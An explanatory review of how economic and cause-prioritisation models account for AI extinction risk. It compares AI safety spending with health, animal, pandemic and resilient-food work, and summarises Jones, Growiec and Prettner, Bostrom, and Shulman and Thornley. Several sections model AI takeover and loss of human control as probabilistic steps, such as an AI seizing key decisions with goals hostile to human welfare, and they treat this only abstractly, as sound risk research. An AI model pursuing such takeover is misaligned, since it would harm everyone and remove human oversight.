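Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive after year 5 or year 25 of the programme, and q is 10% either way. On average, 15 programme years follow arrival, so the expected loss is 1.5 units. Now suppose q is 18% for the early date and 2% for the late one. The mean of q and the chance of extinction by year 30 are both still 10%, but the higher risk now applies to 25 years of benefits and the lower risk to only five. The expected loss is therefore (25 × 18% + 5 × 2%)/2, or 2.3 units, about 50% more than before.

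The modeller replaces q·F(t) in the survival formula with a sum over every possible arrival year up to t. Each term is the chance that AI arrives in that year multiplied by the value of q for that year.

The strength of the link depends on how fast safety research progresses. McAleese guessed that a superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. On that guess, the risk is 41% for arrival at the end of 2031 and 21% for arrival at the end of 2051. If we treat all these catastrophes as extinctions and use both dates in the same example, the programme loses 5.7 units, compared with 4.7 if q is 31% for both. McAleese calls the estimates very uncertain.

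Gan finds a much stronger effect in a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the company develops AI at full speed, the chance of an irreversible loss of human control is 75%. That chance can fall to 8% if the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path up to a year late. Its computing power quadruples in a year, so it can repeat the original path with an eighth of that power instead of half, and keep most of the rest on safety research.

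Both results depend on what people do with the extra time. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. Slowing down without doing such research leaves the danger of each new advance unchanged and adds months of exposure to existing systems. McAleese lists war and a "hardware overhang" as factors that could make a delay increase the risk. A hardware overhang is a stock of unused computing power that would let AI advance suddenly once someone found the right method.

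The modeller therefore has to decide why AI might arrive late before deciding how q should change with the date. If governments slowed development to make it safer, a lower q would be justified, but if the research was harder than expected, it might not be. A Monte Carlo simulation would then draw the arrival date first and draw q from a range that depends on that date. Drawing the two independently will understate the expected loss if early arrival is more dangerous, and overstate it if late arrival is more dangerous.

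## What does leaving AI out do to comparisons between causes?

Leaving AI out rarely changes which of two health programmes ranks higher, and it makes work on nuclear war or pandemics look only slightly better than it should. The omission matters most for AI safety, the research and policy work to stop AI from causing a catastrophe, because a model without AI risk assigns that work no benefit. These conclusions change if surviving AI would make the rest of the future much safer, because anything that helps people reach that future would then be worth far more.

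### Health and animal programmes

The estimated value of slow-acting health programmes depends heavily on benefits in the years after AI arrives. In his exchange with Tan, Grilo estimated that advocacy for soda taxes would keep only 3.88% of its cost-effectiveness if an evaluator ignored all effects after ten years, and 0.637% if the limit were five years. Campaigners need time to win a tax, and the diseases it prevents take years to develop, so nearly all the benefits come after the first decade.

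A ten-year cut-off therefore divides the estimate by 26. An explicit AI term reduces it much less. If AI arrives at the end of year 10 and q is 10%, the campaign's estimate retains its first 3.88% in full and nine-tenths of the rest, or 90.4% in total. If q is 50%, it retains 52%.

This difference can change which programme ranks first. Tan rated salt policy at about 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. Suppose its benefits arrive on the same schedule as those of a soda tax, and that the top charities lose nothing when AI arrives because they prevent deaths within a few years. A q of 10% lowers the ratio from 30 to 27. A ten-year cut-off lowers it to 1.2, and a five-year cut-off to 0.2, which puts the top charities well ahead. This comparison is somewhat unfair to salt policy, because a strict cut-off would also exclude most of the life of a child saved by a bed net.

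Animal campaigns can produce benefits sooner. If a campaign to persuade companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens had benefits from year 3 to year 17, a ten-year cut-off would leave 8 of those 15 years, or 53%. What happens to hens after AI arrives is hard to guess. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, thinks AI could greatly advance cultivated meat within a decade, which would leave fewer hens to help, but farming might continue because many people want "natural" food. Human extinction would end egg farming too, so the factor 1 − q applies to hens much as it does to people.

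### Nuclear war and pandemics

Much of the case for preventing an extinction-level pandemic rests on the future that prevention would protect. Suppose a project lowers the chance of such a pandemic by Δ in the years before AI arrives, and the future after AI is worth V if people survive. If there is a chance q that AI then destroys that future, the project's expected value is Δ × (1 − q) × V. An analyst who leaves AI out values the project at Δ × V, which is too high by a factor of 1/(1 − q).

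The project looks 11% better than it should when q is 10%, twice as good when q is 50%, and ten times as good when q is 90%. If AI might never arrive, q × F replaces q and the error is smaller.

For most published values of q, this error is far smaller than the other errors in such estimates. The same factor applies to nuclear and pandemic work, so it can't change which of the two ranks higher.

The simple case assumes that the project has provided all its protection by the time AI arrives. Some projects provide protection year after year, and AI might make that protection obsolete. Their protection in later years would then add nothing, even if q were zero, as a comparison of emergency foods with AI safety shows below.

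### The q at which AI safety matches a rival

With q at zero, an AI safety project has no extinction risk to reduce, so even a perfect one is worth nothing in the model. Suppose instead that AI is certain to arrive and that $1 billion of safety work removes a fraction f of the risk, lowering it from q to (1 − f) × q. The work is worth f × q × V. A pandemic project of the same cost is worth Δ × (1 − q) × V, and the two are equal when

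q = Δ / (f + Δ)

V cancels out, so people can agree on this ranking even if they disagree about how long or how good the future will be. If the pandemic project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, the break-even q is about 1% when f is 1% and about 9% when f is 0.1%.

Little evidence exists about f. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, assumed that about 500 researchers would be working on safety by the time dangerous AI arrived, each costing $6 million over a career. Doubling that work would therefore cost about $3 billion. On average, they expected the doubling to prevent another 3% of the bad outcomes, or 1% per $1 billion, but their range for its effect ran from 0.1% to 10%.

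### Bed nets, hens and the next few generations

To compare AI safety with bed nets, an analyst has to put a value on avoiding extinction. Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities did this in 2023 by counting only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years, which avoids speculation about the far future. Eight billion people over 150 years is 1.2 trillion years of life, so lowering the chance of extinction by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points, saves about 120 million years on average. If that reduction costs $1 billion, it saves 120 years of life per $1,000. Most of Duffy's simulated results come to about 118 DALYs per basis point.

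In the same model, bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation prevented 19 DALYs per $1,000. Cage-free hen campaigns prevented the equivalent of 1,132 using Rethink Priorities' estimate of hens' capacity for welfare, and 73 using much lower weights for hens.

None of Duffy's existential-risk projects targets a particular danger, so placing AI safety on this scale means starting from the chance that AI causes extinction, q × F. The table shows how high that chance must be for AI safety to match each alternative, ignoring any losses that AI causes to the alternative.

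| Rival | DALYs prevented per $1,000 | Break-even if $1 billion removes 1% of AI risk | Break-even if it removes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 19 | 0.16% | 1.6% |
| Cage-free campaigns, low weights for hens | 73 | 0.62% | 6.2% |
| Cage-free campaigns, Rethink Priorities' weights | 1,132 | 9.6% | 96% |

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's forecasts are on the same scale, since they cover both AI's arrival and what follows it. If f is 1%, AI safety beats bed nets even on the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, though not at the bottom of their confidence interval. If f is 0.1%, it beats bed nets on the AI experts' median of 3% but not on the superforecasters' median. With Rethink Priorities' weights, cage-free campaigns beat both on every group's median. Using means instead of medians would probably give higher chances of extinction, and counting people beyond the next 180 years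 would lower the break-even points.

The fraction f is an average over projects that succeed, fail and do harm. Duffy considers twelve hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. Each has a 20% or 90% chance of affecting the risk. If it does, it has a 55% or 90% chance of lowering the risk, and otherwise raises it. In one example, success would lower the risk by 50 to 150 basis points per $1 billion, but the average reduction is only 6.9 basis points because the project usually has no effect and sometimes raises the risk.

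The five least cost-effective projects prevented between 13 and 200 DALYs per $1,000, and the next four between 374 and 844. Duffy considered the remaining three implausible. A project had to lower the risk by about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as bed nets, and she treated differences of less than tenfold as too uncertain to rank.

Those results are averages, and some donors also care about the chance of wasting their money or doing harm. For donors even slightly averse to such outcomes, every project with a 45% chance of backfiring came out worse than doing nothing. Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst states of the world should instead lean towards preventing extinction. A higher q doesn't help a project that is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it by the same amount.

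### Emergency foods against AI safety

Denkenberger's group compared AI safety with preparing "resilient foods" by the share of humanity's long-term potential that each dollar protects. Resilient foods, such as mushrooms, seaweed and sugar made from plant fibre, need little or no sunlight. They could feed people if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun for years, or if a smaller disaster destroyed a tenth of the world's harvest.

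The researchers ran a Monte Carlo simulation with up to 32,000 samples and two sets of inputs for the foods. One set came from a survey sent to 32 researchers of global catastrophes, of whom a quarter replied, including two of the paper's authors. Anders Sandberg, another author, chose the other set. The average estimate of the loss of humanity's long-term potential after a full-scale nuclear war was 42% in the survey and 7% in Sandberg's inputs. About $100 million of planning and research could prevent 30% of that loss according to the survey, and 20% according to Sandberg.

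Both versions used the same AI model. It gave two-thirds of the weight to an estimate of total existential risk multiplied by AI's share of it, and one-third to a direct estimate of AI risk. Combined, the averages give a risk of about 5% over a century, half of Ord's figure. The researchers then compared funding for foods with additional AI safety spending beyond the first $3 billion.

| Money spent on resilient foods | Cost-effectiveness relative to AI safety, survey inputs | Same, Sandberg's inputs |
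|---|---|---|
| The next dollar, in 2022 | 400 times | 100 times |
| Average over the whole programme | 20 times | 10 times |
| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 times | 3 times |

With the survey inputs, there was an 84% probability that resilient foods were the better use of the 100 millionth dollar. With Sandberg's inputs, it was 93%. For the next dollar, the probability was at least 98% with either set of inputs. The abstract gives slightly higher figures for the 100 millionth dollar. Denkenberger and colleagues could reverse the result only by moving the three to five most important inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges at once. They warned that uncertainty about the model itself greatly reduced their confidence. All of them had worked on resilient foods, and two had also published on AI safety.

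The paper recognises that AI would cut short the usefulness of the foods, either by destroying humanity or by providing better technology. It gives this as one reason for using a shorter horizon for foods than for AI. But the average horizon for foods is still 20 years with the survey inputs and 75 years with those from Sandberg, who based his estimate on how fast industry replaces its equipment.

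Newer arrival forecasts would shorten those horizons. If the foods are equally useful every year until AI arrives, the LEAP experts' dates leave about 83% of a 20-year benefit and 50% of a 75-year one. The 13% yearly hazard from Metaculus leaves 31% and 9%. With that hazard and the survey inputs, the ratio of foods to AI safety for the 100 millionth dollar falls from 6 to about 2. With Sandberg's inputs, it falls from 3 to 0.3, which puts AI safety ahead. The next dollar would still do far more good if spent on foods, about 125 times as much with the survey inputs and 9 times with Sandberg's.

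Early arrival also reduces the value of AI safety work, because the paper counts a researcher's whole career and much of that career would come too late. The adjusted ratios therefore probably favour AI safety too much. Replacing the 5% AI risk with Ord's 10% would nearly halve all the ratios in the table without changing any of the rankings.

### Thorstad's argument about background risk

The factor 1/(1 − q) treats AI as a danger that people face once. A danger that returns every century does far more damage to the value of other work. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this argument in *High risk, low reward*, starting from a model by Ord in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same chance of extinction, r. The expected future is then

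(1 − r)/r centuries

At 20% a century, humanity can expect four more centuries. At 0.1%, it can expect 999.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and changes nothing later. Its value is f centuries, whatever the risk per century, r. A higher r gives the project more risk to remove but shortens the future it saves, and the two effects cancel exactly. If the project instead removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when r is high. Removing one point is worth a hundred times as much when r is 0.2% as when it is 20%.

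People who argue that the world is extremely dangerous may therefore be helping their opponents. Thorstad (2023) calls this a "dialectical flip" in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He adds that risk may be harder to reduce when it is lower, which would weaken the effect.

The same paper applies the argument to pandemics. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated what the world would gain from spending $250 billion to cut biological extinction risk by 1%. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last a million years with ten billion people. One of their three methods gave a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life. When Thorstad added a total risk of 20% per century, the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. With a total risk of 1% per century, it was again $18 to $50. His benchmark for the best health charities is about $100, so changing only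 the background rate can change which cause is more cost-effective.

The increase is 400-fold, compared with 1.25-fold if people face a 20% risk only once. Most high estimates of existential risk rely heavily on AI, so how pandemic work ranks depends on whether the danger from AI recurs every century.

Thorstad sees one good way to combine high risk now with a very valuable future, which is to assume a time of perils. He uses the term for all dangers, unlike Clancy. If the high risk r lasts for N centuries and then falls to s, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth

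f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × (1 − s)/s

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can't exceed f. The second covers the safe future and can be large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is very low. With r at 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.1% per century. If the danger lasts 20 centuries instead, the value is 0.4 centuries. If it lasts two centuries but the risk falls only to 1%, the value is 1.6 centuries.

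Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so sharply. Greater wisdom or international unity might help, but he sees no sign that either could cut the risk by several orders of magnitude. Richer societies might spend more on safety, but that hope rests on a model in which existential risk comes from consumption, while most of the feared dangers come from new technology. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but these are a tiny part of the total risk, and settlement would probably not stop a hostile AI.

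He leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, explaining in a footnote that it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large gap because many people who worry about AI expect safety to come that way.

### If surviving AI makes the future safe

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, argues that AI is a "transition risk", much like Bostrom's step risk. Superintelligence might be impossible, and so never a danger. A friendly AI with a permanent lead over its rivals might end the other existential risks, as McAleese also suggested. The post puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a reader asked why not 0.5% or 50%, the author called the estimate a subjective judgement.

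Ord's estimates show how much this matters. Without AI, his other dangers come to about 7.4% a century. Suppose a project prevents an extinction today, AI arrives soon afterwards with a q of 10%, and "safe" means a total risk of 0.1% a century from then on. The expected future that the project saves is:

| Treatment of AI | Expected future, in centuries |
|---|---|
| Left out | 12.5 |
| A 10% risk in every century | 5 |
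| A single 10% risk, other dangers unchanged | 11.3 |
| The same, with a 10% chance that survival makes the future safe | 100 |
| The same, with a safe future certain after survival | 899 |

Leaving AI out overstates the value of pandemic work in the second and third rows and understates it in the last two. Even a 0.14% chance that surviving AI makes the future safe is enough to cancel the loss from a q of 10%.

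Arvo Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, extends Ord's model. It uses years instead of centuries, lets a project's effect last for any length of time, and allows the risk and the value of each year to change. In one example, the risk is 20% over the first century and about 1% a century after that. Halving the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world as it is now. If the risk stayed at 20% a century forever, the same project would be worth about 2.5 years.

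He also valued a much smaller project, which removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. With constant risk and no growth in the value of a year, it is worth about 3.4 million years of healthy life. A time of perils raises that to about 60 million. Adding a second dangerous period, or "great filter", lowers the value by less than a fifth, so the argument doesn't depend on AI being the last great danger. Growth in the value of a year matters more. If people settle other planets and that value grows with the cube of time, the small project is worth 54,600 years of the present world in a time of perils, compared with a third of a year under constant risk.

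These results depend on a safe period that may never come. In *Charting the precipice*, also for Rethink Priorities, Bernard lists 18 premises that the strongest version of the argument may need. For instance, friendly AI would have to be able to end the other dangers, stop any hostile AI built later, and stay friendly indefinitely. It would also have to be impossible for a malicious group ever to control it, and no unknown danger could remain. Other premises concern whether future lives will be good and whether adding more of them makes the world better.

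If all 18 premises were necessary and independent, and each had a 50% chance of being true, the whole argument would have a 0.00038% chance of being true. At 75% each, it would have a 0.56% chance. Bernard warns against taking these numbers seriously, because the premises are correlated and some may be unnecessary. The gap between the numbers still matters, because the 0.14% threshold falls within it. He concludes that it is reasonable to give the whole argument a low probability, and that anyone who relies on it must be willing to act on a small chance of an enormous benefit.

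A safer future raises the value of AI safety and pandemic work by the same factor, so the break-even q between them doesn't change. If the analyst counts only the near-term benefits of bed nets, a safer future also moves both further ahead of bed nets.

### A model that covers every cause

Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model, released in 2023, lets users compare health, animal and existential-risk projects with their own assumptions. Users can set a separate yearly risk of extinction for each future era, so they can make the risk from AI high at first and lower later. The model measures an existential-risk project by the proportion of yearly risk it removes. A user who enters no AI risk will therefore find no benefit from AI safety.

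The model draws 150,000 samples for each parameter by default. In each run, it randomly determines whether the project works, does nothing or backfires, and AI projects have a considerable chance of backfiring. In most runs the project makes no difference, either because no catastrophe was coming or because one came anyway. Any effect on risk lasts a few decades at most.

By default the model counts the next 1,000 years and limits the population to what the Earth can support. One commenter on Rethink Priorities' announcement found 1,000 years far too short for people who value the distant future and too long for those who care mainly about the next few generations. A developer replied that it was a compromise. Another commenter thought the model could undervalue long-term work by a factor of more than 10^20, because surviving the time of perils might lead to 10^70 happy lives. A critic replied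 that, with today's population, so many lives would require a later extinction risk of about 10^-60 a century, and that nobody could be confident the risk would be that low.

With a long horizon, existential-risk projects have by far the highest expected value under the assumptions the developers find plausible. But with 150,000 samples, the average swings between positive and negative from one run to the next. It settles only after billions of samples, because a few extreme cases contain most of the value. The model also draws each parameter independently. If projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where people would have settled space fastest, the expected value could become hugely negative.

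The example projects are a poor guide to how dangers rank. One commenter noticed that a project to prevent natural disasters scored about as well as the two AI projects, although natural disasters are much less likely to cause extinction. Another asked why the large AI project was more likely to fail than the small one, and a developer agreed that this probably needed changing.

### Which rankings survive a change in the AI term

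Cage-free campaigns should stay ahead of bed nets for almost any value of q. In Duffy's comparison, the campaigns lead by a factor of 59 with Rethink Priorities' weights and nearly four with the low weights, and extinction would end the benefits of both interventions.

Her project that lowers existential risk by 3.2 basis points per $1 billion leads bed nets by about 20 to 1. If that project is about pandemics, q would have to reach 95% to erase the lead, even if AI didn't reduce the value of bed nets at all. A horizon cut-off is much more damaging. If AI arrives in ten years and the analyst stops counting there, only about 10 of the 150 years the project protects still count, and its lead falls to roughly 1.3 to 1.

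The ranking of AI safety against pandemic work is less certain, because it can change within the range of published forecasts. In the earlier example, where $1 billion removes either 1% of AI risk or 0.01 percentage points of pandemic risk, the two projects reduce risk equally if the chance of extinction from AI is about 1%. The tournament's superforecasters, who put that chance at 0.38%, should then fund the pandemic project, while its AI experts, who put it at 3%, should fund AI safety.

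## What do models with an explicit AI term and wide ranges find?

Economists and philosophers have used models with an explicit AI term to study how much to spend on AI safety, whether to build transformative AI at all, and how long to wait before using it. The models give good support for spending some money on safety even if the danger is small, but the amounts vary enormously. The highest acceptable chance of extinction also varies, from 0.28% in one paper to 97% in another, mostly because the authors count different things as benefits.

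### How Jones calculates what to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of the people at risk. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about $85,000).

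In the model, AI either kills everyone at the end of a period of several years or never does. Until then, people can give up some consumption to lower the risk, which is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ0 + φδ0·exp(−αNx)

Here N is the number of people and x is what each of them spends. The risk without any spending is δ0, and φ is the share of it that money can remove, so (1 − φ)δ0 remains however much people spend. The effectiveness of spending is α. Jones sets α through a simpler number, ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate.

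| Input | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ0 | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Removable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP eliminates, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Length of the period in years, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Every value in a range is equally likely. The baseline counts only people alive today and gives no weight to future generations.

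Spending should rise until another dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. With the baseline inputs, Jones finds that this happens at 15.8% of GDP a year, or 1.58 years' GDP over the decade. Spending one year's GDP halves the removable risk, so spending 1.58 years' GDP eliminates 1 − 0.5^1.58 of it, or about two-thirds. The removable risk falls from 0.5% to 0.17%. The other 0.5% remains, so the total risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

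Varying one input at a time changes the answer substantially. It falls to 5.9% of GDP if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 23.2% if the initial risk is 2%. Adding a future generation as large as today's population raises it to 29.5%. The date matters less, as the answer is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is 20 years away.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations. The mean optimal amount was 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs. With initial risks of up to 10%, the mean rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs with an optimal amount of zero fell to 12.8%.

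These figures come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones repeated them in slides that August. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford interview with Jones, also reports a little over 8%, with zeros in about a third of the scenarios. Jones still concludes in the abstract of the final version, a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book, that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified for most combinations of inputs.

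### What the average hides

In this model, the first dollar spent buys the most safety. If even that dollar buys too little safety to be worth spending, the optimal amount is zero. With the other inputs at baseline, this happens when the risk is below about 0.24%.

A zero can mean that the danger is negligible or that money can't reduce it. In the first case a government can work on other problems, but in the second it should look for better ways to reduce the danger. The average combines both kinds of zero with the runs in which spending works well. Fewer than 2% of the runs fall between zero and 1% of GDP, and the runs above zero average about 12%.

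The 8.1% is also an average across runs that Jones solves separately, each as if the government knew every input. A real government has to choose one amount without knowing which run describes the world, so it should weigh the benefits in all the runs together. With the period fixed at ten years, Jones's equation and ranges put the best single amount at about 12% of GDP.

The shape of the distribution affects how often the answer is zero. A risk drawn evenly from 0 to 2% falls below the 0.24% threshold 12% of the time. A lognormally distributed risk with the same 1% mean, and a 90% range from a tenth of the median to ten times the median, falls below it 37% of the time.

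Jones's uniform distribution gives little weight to the very small risks that some forecasters expect. The superforecasters' 0.38% risk, spread evenly over the years to 2100, is about 0.05% per decade. A draw from Jones's distribution has a 2.5% chance of being that low.

### A check in dollars

The optimal amounts look too high for the value of life that Jones uses. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, but it costs each of them about $85,000, more than three times as much. Yet the optimal spending in the model is 1.58 years' GDP.

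The likely cause is a mismatch of units. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption, but it counts a ten-year sacrifice as if it lasted one year. Counting all ten years raises the threshold for any spending from 0.24% to about 2.4%, which is above the top of Jones's range. By a rough estimate, about four-fifths of the simulations would then give zero spending. Including one future generation lowers the threshold to about 0.8%.

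The simpler calculation at the start of the paper avoids this problem because it divides the $100,000 by the number of years. Over two decades, the result is about 5% of GDP a year, assuming the money removes the whole 1% risk.

Smaller amounts are much easier to defend. At $10 million per life, the lives of the roughly 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion. Spending $100 billion, an amount Jones considers easy to justify, pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by 0.003 percentage points. If the initial risk is 1%, the spending has to remove only about 0.3% of that risk.

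The first few billion dollars of safety work may be far more effective than Jones assumes. In his baseline, the first $1 billion removes about 0.001% of the existing risk. Denkenberger's group, in its comparison with emergency foods, assumed 1%, about 900 times as much. If the 1% figure is right, spending $1 billion is worth the cost if the chance of extinction exceeds about 0.003%, and even the superforecasters' estimate for a single decade is well above that.

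Nobody has measured this effectiveness, and some safety work may do harm. In Jones's model, ξ can't fall below zero, so spending never increases the danger. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) observed that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. If such accusations are true of half the spending, the average effect could be close to zero, and no value of life would justify the spending.

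### Would people pay that much to avoid extinction?

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on the model, Chevalier (2025) accepts that society should invest much more but questions the use of the $10 million figure. Agencies developed that figure for dangers such as car crashes, which kill only some people. Jones assumes that extinction is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

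Chevalier looks at asteroid defence to see what governments pay in practice. The United States spent less than $2 billion on planetary defence from 2015 to 2024, including on a successful test to change an asteroid's path. She guesses that these efforts halved the risk of a devastating impact and generously puts their cost at $3 billion. This implies that the country valued each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model.

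That could mean people care less about extinction than the model assumes, or that voters find tiny probabilities hard to judge. This difficulty would be worse for AI because even the experts disagree about the probability. Chevalier adds that countries can benefit from each other's safety work without paying for it. This problem doesn't arise in Jones's model because a single representative person pays all the costs and gets all the benefits.

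### How much risk is worth taking for faster growth?

Jones's spending model assumes that someone will build advanced AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2023), he asked whether anyone should build it. He assumed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone at the start. Someone with logarithmic utility, for whom each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, would accept a 33% chance of extinction. People for whom each doubling adds less than the last would accept 2% or less. If AI also halved death rates, they would accept about 25%.

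In *The Economics of p(doom)*, revised in April 2026, Growiec and Prettner divide the path to catastrophe into four steps. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human welfare from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, there is a probability p₄ that they become harmful later and the AI won't correct them. The total is

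p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If every step has a 50% probability, the first route adds 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Nobody has asked experts for the four probabilities, so instead of forecasting the total, the paper calculates the highest risk that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept.

Without an AI takeover, consumption in the model grows at 1.75% a year. With AI in charge, it grows at 5% to 40% a year, because slow human decisions no longer hold the economy back. If the AI is safe, the takeover brings abundance and is always better than no takeover. The other scenarios are immediate extinction, certain extinction at a later date, and a danger that rises with consumption, either without limit or towards a ceiling.

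The answers depend mainly on risk aversion, θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. This table uses 30% growth and a discount rate of 3%:

| Risk aversion, θ | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction | Highest acceptable ceiling for a mounting yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything below 100% | 20 years after takeover | 8.9% |
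| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 42 years | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years | 0.009% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years | 0.00004% |

If the danger mounts without limit, a planner with θ at 1.5 or above would accept practically no risk. When θ is above 1, wellbeing has a maximum that no amount of consumption can exceed, so an economic boom adds little and extinction takes away nearly everything. Faster growth therefore hardly matters. With θ at 1.5, the acceptable immediate risk rises only from 0.11% for 5% growth to 0.30% for 40% growth.

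Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ of 1.5, but their 0.28% also depends on how far people are from that maximum today. Their published results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life has no value in the model. At that level of consumption, a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. The $10 million that American agencies use comes to about 4.5 years of consumption for each remaining year of life. Matching that figure would require present consumption to be about 11 times the zero-value level, which would raise the acceptable risk to about 20%.

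The authors also calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to make AI safe. They do this for logarithmic utility, again with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate:

| Danger avoided | Share of consumption given up |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| A 10% chance of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years if people survive | 93.9% |
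| A 1% chance at each of those times | 25% |
| A mounting risk with a ceiling of one in a million a year | 1% |

If the risk keeps rising without limit, the share is almost 100%. Patience and faster growth raise these figures because they make the future that extinction would destroy more valuable.

Even if people gave up 87.5% of their consumption, 30% growth would make up the loss in about seven years, leaving them seven years behind where they could have been. The sacrifice would be much harder to bear if the boom came late or never came.

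These shares are the value of complete safety, which isn't available. The paper has no equivalent of Jones's φ and ξ, so it can't be used to calculate how much a government should spend on research that might fail. Its results do support its claim that the world spends too little, given the estimate it cites of only about $50 million for work on catastrophic AI risk in 2020.

### When waiting also costs lives

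About 170,000 people die every day, and a sufficiently capable AI might save many of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares this possible benefit with the danger from AI itself, counting only the interests of people already alive.

He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a chance x of killing everyone, lengthens the average life if

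(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The highest acceptable risk is therefore about 97%. This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI adds only 20 years to the average life, the limit falls to 33%. With the full 1,400 years but a 3% discount rate, it falls to 44%.

The choice between now and never is artificial, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. Without discounting, the best delay is

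t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀, which is 1 in 40, and m₁, which is 1 in 1,400. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. It gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls by 1% a year | By 10% a year | By 50% a year |
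|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 99% | 36 years | 16 years | 4.9 years |

A higher initial risk never shortens the justified wait, but faster safety progress can lengthen or shorten it. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting reduces it too little to be worthwhile. If it falls by 50% a year, most of the reduction happens within four years. Discounting usually lengthens the wait in this version, because the extra centuries of life count for less. For a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, a 3% discount rate lengthens the wait from 8 months to 2.6 years.

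Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, when they can study it directly before releasing it widely. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, developers should launch earlier if the results are good and later if they are bad.

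The best date also differs between people, because someone who is old or seriously ill has less time to wait than a healthy 20-year-old. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, everyone could wait longer. Bostrom warns that a real pause might backfire, for instance by moving the work to less careful developers, so he doesn't treat the results as policy advice.

Bostrom's 97% and the 0.28% in *The Economics of p(doom)* are compatible. In Bostrom's model, everyone alive will soon die without AI, so a successful launch would give them many more years of life. Growiec and Prettner's planner values a society that continues as new people replace those who die, and that society gains little from AI except more consumption. Jones's figure jumps from 2% to 25% when AI halves death rates, which shows the same difference within one model. Bostrom leaves out future generations for now, but notes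 his earlier finding that very long delays could be worthwhile if their interests count.

### A case that needs only a small reduction in risk

Shulman and Thornley avoid most of these disputes in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, applied to people alive today, justifies much more spending to reduce the combined risk from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis, whereas an argument based on the far future could demand sacrifices that voters would never accept.

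They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and estimate an American's risk in four steps:

1. Ord gives a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century, 3% from engineered pandemics, and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%.
2. At a constant rate, that is 1.85% per decade.
3. At least 5 billion of about 9 billion people would die, so each person's risk is at least 1.03%.
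4. Some people will die of other causes first, which lowers it to about 1%, or roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

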